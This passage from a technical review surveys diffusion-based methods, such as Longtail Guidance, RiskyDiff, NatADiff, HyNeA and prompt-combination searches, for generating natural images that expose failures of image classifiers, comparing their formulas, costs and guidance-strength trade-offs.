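$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - s\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),$$

where $s$ is a scale factor. The sampler then proceeds as usual with $\hat\epsilon$ in place of the original prediction. The minus sign is there because the sampler removes predicted noise from the image. Predicting less noise in some direction leaves more of that direction in the picture.

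Bayes' rule implies a gradient scale of $s = 1$, but Dhariwal and Nichol found that this was too weak for a generator without class labels. The classifier assigned the intended class a probability of around 50%, but the images didn't look like that class until they raised the scale to $s = 10$. The larger scale is equivalent to replacing $p(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)^s$, which concentrates the samples on images where the classifier assigns $y$ a high probability. If a tester uses loss as the hardness score, the factor becomes $p(y \mid x)^{-w}$, and the gradient pushes samples toward images where that probability is low.

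Noise is an obstacle to using this method for testing, because the classifier under test learned from clean photographs and its output on a noisy image means little. Ho and Salimans point out that, for this reason, a ready-made classifier generally cannot be used to guide the sampler. Fine-tuning a copy on noisy images would produce a different model, whose weaknesses may not match those of the original. Hayden and colleagues add that training the deployed classifier itself to handle noise would waste capacity on inputs it will never receive in use.

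The other obstacle is that the classifier takes an image made of pixels, while a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion works on a code of 64 by 64 by 4 numbers. Simply decoding the current code doesn't help much, because the decoded picture still contains the noise.

### Longtail Guidance step by step

Hayden and colleagues call their method Longtail Guidance, after the "long tail" of rare and difficult cases. It scores the decoded clean-image estimate, which deals with both obstacles, and leaves the weights of the generator and classifier unchanged. Sampling begins with a random code $z_T$ and a generic prompt such as "a photo of a school bus". Each step then has six parts:

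1. Estimate the clean code $\hat z_0$ by removing the predicted noise from the current noisy one.
2. Decode the estimate into pixels, $\hat x = D(\hat z_0)$.
3. Run the classifier under test on $\hat x$ and compute the hardness score $h(\hat x)$.
4. Take the gradient of the score back to the noisy code. By the chain rule, this is a product of three derivatives:
$$\nabla_{z_t} h = \frac{d\hat z_0}{d z_t} \times \frac{d\hat x}{d\hat z_0} \times \frac{d h}{d\hat x}.$$
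5. Correct the noise prediction:
$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - w\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t} h.$$
6. Use $\hat\epsilon$ to compute the next code $z_{t-1}$ with the ordinary DDIM formula.

The derivative $dh/d\hat x$ shows which pixel changes would make the image harder for the classifier. The derivative $d\hat x/d\hat z_0$ converts these into changes to the clean code, and $d\hat z_0/dz_t$, computed by backpropagating through the denoising network, converts those into changes to the noisy code. Altering pixels only through the generator may help keep the changes plausible, but a decoder can still produce unnatural patterns from an unusual code.

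Hayden and colleagues use $\sigma_t$ both for the factor in the correction and for the fresh noise in the DDIM formula. The fresh noise is zero in deterministic sampling, so using the same value for the factor would remove the steering. The factor is presumably the noise level $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's version.

### How far one step moves the image

The effect of a step is easiest to calculate when the gradient has a fixed length. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, which presents a method called RiskyDiff. They also score the decoded clean-image estimate, but divide the gradient by its own length:

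$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta - s\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\frac{\nabla_{z_t} S}{\|\nabla_{z_t} S\|}.$$

Here $S$ is the classifier's loss on the intended class, plus a small term that rewards resemblance to the class name. The predicted noise enters the clean-code estimate with a factor of $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, so the correction moves the estimate in the direction of the gradient by

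$$s \times \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

The cumulative signal level $\alpha_t$ rises from near 0 at the start of sampling to near 1 at the end. The estimate moves by 4.8 times the scale $s$ at $\alpha_t = 0.04$, by $0.36/0.8 = 0.45$ times the scale at $\alpha_t = 0.64$, and by only $0.04/0.98 \approx 0.04$ times the scale at $\alpha_t = 0.96$. This form of steering therefore acts mainly while the model is still determining the picture's layout, and has little direct influence on the final details.

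The DDIM formula cancels most of the movement at any one step, because it adds back part of the corrected noise prediction. If the next signal level after 0.64 is 0.70, the change in the clean estimate contributes $0.837 \times 0.45 \approx 0.377$ to the next code, and the change in the added noise subtracts $0.548 \times 0.6 \approx 0.329$, so the next code moves by a net of about 0.05 times the scale. Changing the picture visibly takes many steps that move the code in roughly the same direction.

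Yu and colleagues used a scale of 10 on ImageNet, which would move the clean estimate by 4.5 at $\alpha_t = 0.64$. If that change were spread evenly over the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion code, each number would move by about 0.035, compared with a standard deviation of 1 in the starting noise. The gradient can instead concentrate the change in one part of the picture.

Dividing the gradient by its length makes the size of the push independent of how confident the classifier is. This is useful with a loss score, whose raw gradient can be tiny when the classifier is confidently right. But the sampler then pushes just as hard when the gradient is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise, as can happen when entropy is near its maximum. Normalised steering also doesn't correspond to one fixed $w$ in the reweighted distribution, so a scale of 10 in RiskyDiff is not comparable to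 a weight of 10 in Longtail Guidance.

### Why the classifier needs no retraining

Longtail Guidance depends on the clean-image estimate being good enough for a classifier trained on photographs. Hayden and colleagues found that these estimates began to resemble natural images within the first 10% of denoising steps, while images decoded directly from the noisy codes stayed visibly noisy for about the first 90%.

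They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a network's features on two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. For nearly all of the denoising, the clean-image estimates were much closer to real ImageNet photographs than the decoded noisy codes.

The steering took effect correspondingly early. Using entropy as the score, they generated images with weights of 0, 5 and 15. The entropies for the three weights differed clearly within the first quarter of the steps when they scored the clean-image estimate, but only in the last 5% when they scored the decoded noisy code. By then the generator can do little more than adjust fine detail, so changing the viewpoint or shape is practically impossible.

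A higher score could still come from an invisible pattern that confuses the classifier. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue that plain guidance from an off-the-shelf classifier tends to produce ordinary adversarial perturbations, because the generator pulls the sample toward natural images while the classifier pulls it toward the nearest image that it will misclassify. That image is often only a tiny perturbation away. In their example, the pictures made with and without this guidance looked almost identical.

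Dhariwal and Nichol did not encounter this problem, even at ten times the theoretical scale. Collins and colleagues suggest this is because training on noisy images also makes a classifier more resistant to adversarial perturbations. Testers who leave the classifier unchanged don't get this added resistance.

The two sets of results may both be correct. Longtail Guidance steers toward images that make the classifier uncertain in general, whereas Collins and colleagues pushed toward a particular wrong class, such as "toilet paper" for a picture of a tiger. Few natural tigers resemble toilet paper, so a perturbation may be the only small change that produces that answer. There are many natural ways to make a bus harder to recognise, and Hayden and colleagues' examples include visible changes, such as objects cut off by the frame. An individual failure can be checked by comparing the guided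 image with an unguided one generated from the same starting noise. If the two look the same but the classifier's answer changes, the failure is probably due to a perturbation.

### What the decoder costs

Longtail Guidance runs the decoder and computes gradients through it at every sampling step, while ordinary generation runs the decoder only once per image. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 sampling steps and eight H100 GPUs, Hayden and colleagues generated 6.32 images per second without guidance and 1.01 with it.

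Decoding accounts for most of the extra computing resources needed, because it expands the 16,384 numbers of the code into the 786,432 numbers of a 512 by 512 colour image. Calculating the gradient requires keeping the intermediate results in memory, which took 45 GB for a batch of eight images. The researchers had not optimised their code, and recomputing some of these results instead of storing them would save memory but take longer.

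At these rates, generating the 110,400 images for the Pets dataset would take about 30 hours with guidance and 5 hours without. That is long but manageable for a training dataset. A tester looking for failure modes may need only a few hundred images per class, and the time people spend checking them probably matters more than the time needed to generate them.

### Universal Guidance and stronger optimisation

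Before Longtail Guidance, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) scored the clean-image estimate in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* to steer a generator with networks for tasks such as face recognition and object detection. Their "forward guidance" corrects the noise prediction in essentially the same way as Longtail Guidance, except that it lowers a loss to make the image satisfy a request. They add two procedures for cases where forward guidance is not enough.

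"Backward guidance" first optimises the clean estimate directly. It takes several gradient steps to find a change $\Delta$ that best satisfies the request, then adjusts the noise prediction to match:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}}\;\Delta.$$

Substituting this into the formula for $\hat z_0$ shows that a backward correction moves the clean estimate by exactly $\Delta$ at every noise level. It therefore avoids the factor that limits RiskyDiff's late steps, which shrinks a correction's effect on the clean estimate to 4% of its scale at $\alpha_t = 0.96$.

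"Self-recurrence" adds noise back after a denoising step and repeats the step several times, which gives the generator more chances to produce a natural image that matches the request. Bansal and colleagues introduced it because their guided images often had artefacts, and for some requests they found no guidance strength that produced an image both realistic and correct.

Hayden and colleagues tried Universal Guidance with their hardness scores. The method raised the scores, but the images no longer looked like plausible examples of the task, and the repeated optimisation required much more computation. Their evidence for the loss of plausibility is a set of side-by-side pictures, which don't show how often it happens or whether milder settings would avoid it. Bansal and colleagues themselves used no backward steps with Stable Diffusion, because forward guidance worked well enough there.

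Backward guidance is the more likely cause of the trouble. Optimising an image directly to confuse a classifier is close to an ordinary adversarial attack on the latent code. A natural image can usually match a requested face or outline, but if the only goal is to raise uncertainty, unnatural images can achieve it too, and several rounds of optimisation make them easier to reach. Self-recurrence seems a less likely cause, since Collins and colleagues use a similar procedure to protect image quality.

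### NatADiff and the overlap between two classes

NatADiff steers the image toward the overlap between the true class and a chosen wrong class, so that it includes a misleading feature but still shows the intended object. The method is based on Collins and colleagues' observation that photographs misclassified in practice often contain something associated with the wrong class. For instance, a classifier that relies on ocean backgrounds to recognise sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand.

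For a tiger that the classifier should mistake for toilet paper, the method computes three noise predictions at each step. One uses no prompt, one uses "tiger", and one uses "toilet paper and tiger". Let $v_y$ be the difference that the prompt "tiger" makes to the prediction, and $v_{\text{both}}$ the difference that the combined prompt makes. The corrected prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y + \mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{both}} - s\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;g,$$

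where $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the two prompts and $g$ is the classifier's gradient toward "toilet paper", scaled to length 1. The number $\mu$ controls how much the combined prompt counts. At $\mu = 0$ only the tiger prompt and the classifier's gradient remain. Collins and colleagues started at 0.2 in all their experiments.

The method discourages adversarial perturbations by averaging the classifier's logits over the whole image, several crops and mirrored versions. A perturbation that works on one version often fails on another, whereas a visible object remains in most of them. In the researchers' first experiments, the averaged gradient did not lead to natural-looking errors without the combined prompt. They suspect that the gradient pushed the image away from natural images when no suitable failure was nearby.

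NatADiff starts using the classifier's gradient only after about 30% of the noise schedule has passed, so that the prompts can first establish a mixture of the two classes. It then repeats some of the middle steps, as in self-recurrence. If the finished image still doesn't produce the chosen error, NatADiff raises $\mu$ and $s$ and tries again. With 200 sampling steps and these repetitions, each image takes about 90 seconds on an RTX 4090, compared with about 9 seconds for RiskyDiff on the older RTX 3090.

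The resulting errors are less specific to one classifier. Collins and colleagues generated images against ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception-v3; both are convolutional networks. Inception-v3 classified 70.3% of unguided images correctly. Plain classifier guidance reduced this to 57.6%, and NatADiff to 31.7% when its wrong target classes had names similar in meaning to the true one. This is good evidence that NatADiff's images contain more than a perturbation tuned to ResNet-50.

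Misclassified images are weaker evidence that a classifier is wrong when the prompt asks for two classes, because the picture may contain both, or something halfway between them, and either answer could then be reasonable. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the images guided to fool ResNet-50 resembled the natural failures in ImageNet-A more closely than unguided images did (FID fell from 86.6 to 53.8), but they resembled ordinary ImageNet photographs less (FID rose from 27.2 to 42.8).

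NatADiff also builds in the assumption that classifiers fail because an image contains features of the wrong class. It can readily find a bus that the classifier mistakes for a tractor because the scene has parts of a tractor in it. It is less suited to finding a bus that the classifier misses because the bus is on its side, since neither the prompt nor the chosen wrong class suggests that view. Longtail Guidance does not specify a cause in advance, so it could find more kinds of failure, but it gives the generator less help in finding natural ones.

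## Other ways to search a generator for failures

Gradient guidance needs the classifier's gradient and a sampler that the tester can modify. Other methods leave the sampling formula unchanged. They optimise the generator's noise and text inputs, train a small network beside it, breed new starting codes at random, or vary the words of the prompt. Some need only the classifier's output probabilities, and some produce failures that already come with a description.

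### Optimising the generator's inputs

With deterministic DDIM sampling, a tester can compute the classifier's loss on the finished image and backpropagate it through the decoder and every denoising step to the starting noise and the encoded prompt. The tester adjusts these inputs slightly, generates the image again and repeats. This doesn't rely on a rough early prediction of the image, but each adjustment requires a complete generation and a backward pass through it.

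*SD-NAE* changes a single input. Stable Diffusion's text encoder starts by turning each word of the prompt into a list of numbers called a token embedding. For the prompt "a high-quality image of a cat", the method keeps the noise $z$ and all the other words fixed, and searches for a new embedding $\hat e$ to replace the original embedding $e$ of "cat":

$$\min_{\hat e}\; L\big(f(G(z, \hat e)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, R(\hat e, e).$$

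Here $G$ generates the image and $f$ is the classifier under test. To make the classifier mistake the cat for a particular wrong class, the tester sets $y$ to that class and uses the ordinary loss for $L$. To provoke any mistake, the tester sets $y$ to "cat" and uses the negative loss. The term $R$ grows as the embedding moves away from the original, which helps keep a cat in the image. With only 20 small steps the embedding can't move far, so $\lambda$ can often be zero.

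The researchers tried this on a ResNet-50 with ten ImageNet classes and 20 starting noises for each. The network labelled all 200 starting images correctly. A search counted as a success if the network mislabelled any image along the way in which the researchers could still see the intended object, and 43.5% of searches succeeded. Optimising the starting noise instead succeeded 10% of the time, and optimising the whole encoded prompt 20%. The researchers suspect that the gradient weakens as it passes back through the denoising steps to the noise, and that optimising the whole prompt wastes changes on words that have little to do with the object.

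The successful images differed from the originals in colour, background, viewpoint and style. In one, the network mistook a candle for a matchstick. The 43.5% may not apply to other classes, because the researchers kept only classes that the network recognised in at least 90% of ordinary generated images, then picked ten with clear meanings. Both the originals and the new images were only 128 pixels wide, so low resolution alone doesn't explain the errors. Each new image took about a minute and 22 GB of memory to generate. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) still used the method as a baseline, and extended the search to a generator of 3D objects.

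### How DiG-IN exposed errors in CLIP

DiG-IN, by Augustin and colleagues, optimises many more inputs. It adjusts the starting noise and, for each denoising step, separate copies of the encoded prompt and of the empty prompt used in classifier-free guidance. The researchers used 25 denoising steps and 15 rounds of optimisation, and recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Like NatADiff, DiG-IN discourages adversarial perturbations by averaging over crops of the image. It uses 16 random crops with a little noise added.

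The most informative results came from comparing a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The researchers started from an ordinary picture of a class and raised CLIP's probability for that class while lowering ConvNeXt's. This finds images that CLIP wrongly accepts as members of the class, whereas most searches look for members that a classifier misses.

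| Class that CLIP reported | What the optimised image showed |
|---|---|
| Waffle iron | A waffle |
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" against a background of outer space |

In all four cases, CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name regardless of how they fit together. Replacing ConvNeXt with a vision transformer led to much the same errors, which suggests that they come from CLIP. For such images, a person checking the label has to confirm that the waffle iron is absent rather than present.

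Augustin and colleagues then looked for similar real pictures in LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. They found many that confirmed the bridge and spoon errors, but only a few that fitted the space bar pattern. ConvNeXt also classified some pictures of real waffles as waffle irons with high confidence, so that mistake is not unique to CLIP.

The evidence is strongest for bridges, because ImageNet has a "viaduct" class for stone bridges. CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts in the validation set as steel arch bridges. When the researchers edited some of these photographs until CLIP classified them as viaducts, the shape of the arch changed, so CLIP appears to use that shape to separate the two classes. A tester could have found the viaduct error by sorting the mistakes in the test set, but the spoon error would be much harder to find that way, because a test set mostly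 contains pictures of its own classes.

### Training a small control network for each image

A more recent method, HyNeA, changes the generator's behaviour without changing its original weights. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, based it on ControlNet, a widely used add-on for diffusion models. ControlNet copies some of the generator's layers, gives the copies an extra input such as an outline drawing, and adds their output to that of the frozen originals:

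$$h_j = F_j(h_{j-1}) + \gamma\, G_j\big(h_{j-1} + \phi(c)\big).$$

Here $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$, $F_j$ is the original layer, $G_j$ is the trainable copy, $c$ is the extra input, $\phi$ converts $c$ to the right shape, and $\gamma$ sets its influence. That influence starts at zero, so the first image is the same one the original generator would have made.

ControlNet normally learns from many pairs of drawings and images. A tester has no such pairs for failures that nobody has seen yet. HyNeA therefore uses the classifier's own output as the extra input $c$ and trains the copied layers afresh for every test image. It minimises

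$$\|X' - X\|_F + \mathrm{CE}\big(f(X'),\, t\big),$$

where $X$ is the first image and $X'$ the current one. The first term is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The second is the classifier's loss (cross-entropy) for a chosen wrong class $t$. The search generates the whole image, updates the copied layers and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

The researchers tested three ImageNet classifiers on ten classes. They also tested a network that recognises facial attributes such as eyeglasses, and the object detector YOLOv8 on road scenes. They compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which mixes the latent codes of a GAN, and with GIFTbench, which, judging by its description, is the evolutionary search of Maryam and colleagues. About 20 people rated some of the ImageNet results.

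| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: images that caused an error | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| Facial attributes: images that caused an error | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| Road scenes: detections that changed | 100% | not tested | 72% |
| Raters who still saw the intended class | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

In the human ratings, HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is large enough to be convincing, but its advantage over GIFTbench could change with more images. Raters saw 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only four from GIFTbench, which supports only two of the ten classes. Agreement between raters was also only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement).

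High ratings also don't rule out adversarial perturbations, since people would rate those images as realistic and correctly labelled too. HyNeA penalises every changed pixel and stops at the first error, so it tends to make small changes. The changes are still visible, however, and the ImageNet results averaged about 0.3 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference on which identical images score 0.

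In every ImageNet case, the classifier switched to the class it had originally ranked second. HyNeA therefore seems best at showing which details separate the classifier's top two classes. It is unlikely to turn a bus on its side, because that would change nearly every pixel and incur a large penalty.

### Evolutionary search with output probabilities only

A tester who can reach a classifier only through an online service may receive its probabilities but no gradients. Maryam and colleagues deal with this by using a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. For a picture of a pizza, it works as follows:

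1. **Seed.** Draw a random starting code and generate an image from the pizza prompt. If the classifier doesn't answer "pizza", discard the code and draw another.
2. **First population.** Make 25 copies of the code and add different random noise to each.
3. **Score.** Generate an image from every code and compute the margin between "pizza" and its strongest rival class.
4. **Stop or continue.** If any margin is negative, return that image. Give up after 250 rounds.
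5. **Selection.** Keep the ten codes with the lowest margins.
6. **Crossover.** Fill the 15 free places with children. For each child, pick two of the ten survivors, cut both codes at the same random point, and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. Parents (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) cut in the middle give (1, 2, 7, 8).
7. **Mutation.** Add noise to each child, limit its values to the range found in ordinary codes, and return to step 3.

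The ten best codes survive unchanged, so the lowest margin cannot rise. If it stays the same for a round, the algorithm doubles the size of the mutations to get the search unstuck. Once the margin falls, the mutations return to their original size.

The researchers tested a VGG19 network on images of teddy bears and pizzas generated by a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. With small initial mutations, the search found an error for 99% of the teddy bear seeds, after an average of 48 rounds, and for 97% of the pizza seeds, after an average of 84. With mutations ten times as large, it found an error for every seed, in about 7 rounds for teddy bears and 13 for pizzas, but people judged that many of the teddy bear images no longer showed a teddy bear. Each image took nearly two seconds to generate, so if the program generates each round's 25 images one after another, finding a teddy bear failure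 takes about 40 minutes with small mutations and 5 with large ones.

The search is slow because a random change to a code of 16,384 numbers rarely helps. In the comparison by Weissl and colleagues, GIFTbench needed an average of 282 to 700 classifier evaluations to find each ImageNet failure, while HyNeA needed 17 to 25. GIFTbench took only about two to three times as long to run, however, because HyNeA has to compute gradients through the entire generation process.

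Two methods from 2026 replace much of this random search by moving codes in a chosen direction. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) pairs each seed with "anchor" codes from other classes and moves the seed toward each anchor, producing one new test per pair without rounds of optimisation. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) mixes the codes of a GAN and uses a binary search to find the right mixture. On handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, this found more errors than randomly pulling codes toward the average, and the images were more varied and more often valid.

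One risk of moving an image toward another class is that the classifier changes its answer where the image really is halfway between the two. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that some of the inconsistencies it finds may arise near ambiguous predictions.

### Testing combinations of words

The methods so far return an image, and someone still has to work out what is unusual about it. Searching over prompts can avoid this step. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the conditions to test, generates images for many combinations of them, and ranks the combinations by how badly the classifier does on them.

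Prompts need to name each combination of attributes because a generic prompt leaves out many of them. The researchers generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and used CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, type and background. At least one combination made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompts named the combinations, each made up more than 0.5%, where an equal share would be 1%.

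For minivans, the researchers varied viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible prompts. They tested only 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of three values appeared at least once. With 16 images per prompt, this cut the number of images from about 300,000 to 19,680. They ranked prompts by the median probability that the classifier gave the correct class, so that a few badly drawn images would have little effect.

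One of the worst prompts described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer labelled 300 out of 1,000 such images "snowplow". When the researchers started from a plain rear view and changed only one of size, colour, weather or background, the error rate never exceeded 3%, so a tester who changed one condition at a time would have missed this failure. The model probably made the error because snowploughs are often orange and photographed in snow, and a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plough.

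VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the same images as snowploughs, while ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% that way, so most of the images probably did show minivans. The researchers also found 16 matching photographs in LAION-5B, of which VGG16 misclassified eight and ConvNeXt-B six. These photographs confirm that the weakness exists, but ConvNeXt-B's error rate was 38% on them and only 1% on the generated images. The 38% is imprecise because the photographs were few and hand-picked, but the gap is far too large to be chance. A low error rate on generated images is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safe.

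The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities. Its choice of prompts doesn't depend on the classifier, so a tester can generate the images once and reuse them for every new model. But somebody has to think of terms such as "orange" and "snowy forest" beforehand. Some groups of images, such as those that share a particular geometric layout, are also hard to describe in a prompt, a related problem that Metzen and colleagues call the "language bottleneck."

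### Optimised prompts and edited captions

One way around the language bottleneck is to search among prompts that aren't made of words. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, fill a prompt with placeholder tokens and optimise their embeddings $w$ to raise the classifier's average loss:

$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g(y, w)}\, L\big(f(x),\, y\big),$$

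where $g(y,w)$ generates images of class $y$ from the prompt. They call the results adversarial prompts. *SD-NAE* adjusts an embedding for one starting noise at a time, whereas an adversarial prompt has to work across many images. If it does, and the labels are right, it is better evidence of a systematic weakness than a single picture would be. But the optimised embeddings don't correspond to readable text, so someone still has to look at the images to describe the failure afterwards.

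This search also produced images with wrong labels. For photographs of African wildlife from automatic cameras, the researchers kept the animal's pixels fixed and let the generator redraw only the surroundings. The search then added a second animal, such as an elephant next to a giraffe, which made the single label wrong. They solved this by maximising the entropy of the classifier's prediction instead of its loss, because a clearly visible elephant would make the classifier confident and so lower the entropy. For other tasks, they stopped the optimisation early or started from a noisy version of a real image.

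The adversarial prompts for this dataset put animals in snow. The classifier is weak on such images, but they have little relevance to cameras in grassland. The researchers then added a second term that rewards similarity, measured with CLIP, to unlabelled photographs from the intended location. The new images showed animals camouflaged in grassland. A small set of unlabelled photographs can therefore direct the search toward failures that are likely to occur in use.

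*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest changes to real images, with no optimisation and no influence from the classifier at any step. One model first writes a caption for the image. A language model then picks out details that can change without affecting the label, proposes alternatives and rewrites the caption, so that "a yellow bird on a twig" might become "a blue bird on a twig". ControlNet generates a new image from the rewritten caption and the outlines of the original image.

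The researchers made 125,000 images this way from 25,000 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-18 got 53.3% of them wrong, compared with 5.3% of the original test images, and ResNet-152 got 42.3% wrong, compared with 1.5%. The increase is hard to interpret because ResNet-18 normally misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet's validation images, so the originals were unusually easy for it, and because redrawing an image from its outlines may cause errors even if the caption stays the same. Testing the classifiers on images regenerated from unedited captions would show how many errors come from the edits.

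The results of the two human checks are also inconsistent. In a random sample of 300 images, 99.7% kept their label, but among images that ResNet-18 got wrong, only 82.7% did. If 17.3% of the misclassified images were invalid, and 53.3% of all images were misclassified, then at least 9% of all images should be invalid, or about 28 in a sample of 300, but the raters found only one. The second check is more relevant to a tester, who will mostly look at images that the classifier got wrong.

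A language model can also use the classifier's answers to choose what to test next. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives an AI agent tools for generating images from prompts and reading the classifier's confidence in each. For example, the agent can generate the same scene in different seasons to see whether the confidence changes. The agent describes failures in readable words and doesn't need a fixed list of conditions, but it can test only what it can put into words.

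### Choosing a search method

When testers can list the conditions that matter, word combinations are a sensible place to start, because the words describe any failure found and the same images can be used to test several classifiers. Testers can then use gradient guidance or optimised inputs to look for variations that the list left out, but they will have to describe any they find. Evolutionary search is mainly useful when gradients are unavailable. None of these methods can find failures on images that the generator cannot produce.

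The costs below come from different hardware and image sizes, so they give only a rough idea of the differences.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the classifier | Reported cost | Failures it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | Each denoising step | Gradients | About 8 GPU-seconds per image | Hard views with no cause specified in advance |
| Optimised inputs | Noise or encoded prompt | Gradients | About a minute per 128-pixel image | Variations without a name, or disagreements between two classifiers |
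| Control network per image | Weights of an added network | Gradients | 64–98 seconds per ImageNet failure | Details that separate a class from its closest rival |
| Evolutionary search | Starting noise | Probabilities | 190–213 seconds per ImageNet failure | Errors close to a correctly classified image |
| Word combinations | Words in the prompt | Probabilities | 19,680 reusable images for one class | Rare combinations of known conditions |
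| Adversarial prompts | Embeddings shared by many images | Gradients | 1,000 or more optimisation steps per prompt | Settings or styles that cause many errors |
| Caption editing | Caption of a real image | Final answers | About 3 GPU-seconds per image | Changes of colour, weather or setting |

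## Setting the strength of the guidance

A tester who steers a generator with a classifier's gradient has to choose a guidance weight. If the weight is too low, most images are typical and the classifier gets them right. If it is too high, many images look unreal or no longer show the intended class, and the tester learns little about the classifier's weaknesses from its errors on them.

### More failures, fewer recognisable objects

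Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off for RiskyDiff using a ResNet-50 and the 60 classes of NICO++. RiskyDiff's guidance scale sets the length of each push. The last column gives the FID between the generated images and the real photographs that the network misclassifies. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

| Guidance scale | Error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 17.8 |
| 1 | 8.6% | 17.8 |
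| 5 | 21.4% | 17.7 |
| 10 | 40.2% | 17.5 |
| 20 | 58.8% | 18.4 |
| 30 | 65.7% | 19.6 |
| 50 | 73.8% | 20.3 |

At the lowest scale, the network misclassified 6.9% of the generated images, compared with 17.1% of real photographs from the settings it was trained on. The scale had to reach about 5 before generated images were as hard as real ones.

When the researchers looked through the images, they found that many more did not show their class once the scale went above 20, though they give no counts. The setting with the highest error rate therefore need not be the best. Raising the scale from 20 to 50 produces about a quarter more failures, but if the share of failures that still show their class drops by more than about a fifth, the tester ends up with fewer useful failures and more images to discard.

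Yu and colleagues chose a scale of 10 for most datasets, partly because it had the lowest FID. This is weak support for the choice, because FID hardly changed between scales of 0.1 and 10, while the error rate rose almost sixfold. For PACS, which has only seven classes, they used 20 to get more failures.

### Why strong guidance damages images

Some of the damage comes from errors in the generator's noise predictions, which are never exact. Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, show how guidance can make harmless errors harmful. Some errors move samples around without changing how common each kind of image is, much as stirring an evenly mixed liquid leaves it evenly mixed. Guidance shifts the samples to a different distribution, where the same errors do change how common each kind is. In a simple case with Gaussian mixtures,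 this effect can account for most of the gap between a learned generator and a perfect one when guidance is strong.

Luo and colleagues studied classifier-free guidance, but their result probably applies to guidance by a classifier's gradient too, since that gradient also moves samples away from the distribution the generator learned. If so, a high guidance weight can produce generator artefacts unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses.

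*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) used ordinary classifiers to steer a generator toward a class, rather than away from it. Above a certain scale, the guidance overpowered the generator and the samples no longer fitted the data. In one stabilised version, this happened only at scales above 500. A tester therefore can't copy a safe scale from another paper and has to find the limit for each combination of generator, score and formula.

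### RiskyDiff's safeguards

RiskyDiff is designed to keep the intended class in the picture while raising the classifier's loss. Its generator, Stable unCLIP, takes the class name and a CLIP image embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what a picture shows. Yu and colleagues compute the mean and variance of these embeddings over the real validation images of a class, then draw new embeddings from a normal distribution with these values. This gives the generator a second indication of the class. But they draw each number in the embedding independently, so some embeddings may combine features that never occur together in real images.

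They then screen the embeddings with an error predictor, a small network that learns from the validation set which embeddings belong to misclassified images. They keep drawing embeddings until the network predicts an error. Screening doesn't directly keep an image true to its label, but it produces more failures at the same guidance scale, so a lower scale may be enough. It also directs the search toward the kinds of failure already in the validation set, which is a drawback for testers looking for new ones.

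The last safeguard adds a term to the score that rewards similarity between the image and the class name, as measured by CLIP:

$$S = L\big(f(\hat x),\, y\big) + \lambda\; h(\hat x)\cdot t_y,$$

where $h(\hat x)$ is CLIP's embedding of the clean-image estimate, $t_y$ is its embedding of the class name, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. With the guidance scale fixed at 10, the results were:

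| $\lambda$ | Error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.3% | 19.7 |
| 0.0001 | 40.2% | 17.5 |
| 0.001 | 36.3% | 17.3 |
| 0.01 | 27.5% | 17.3 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 17.2 |

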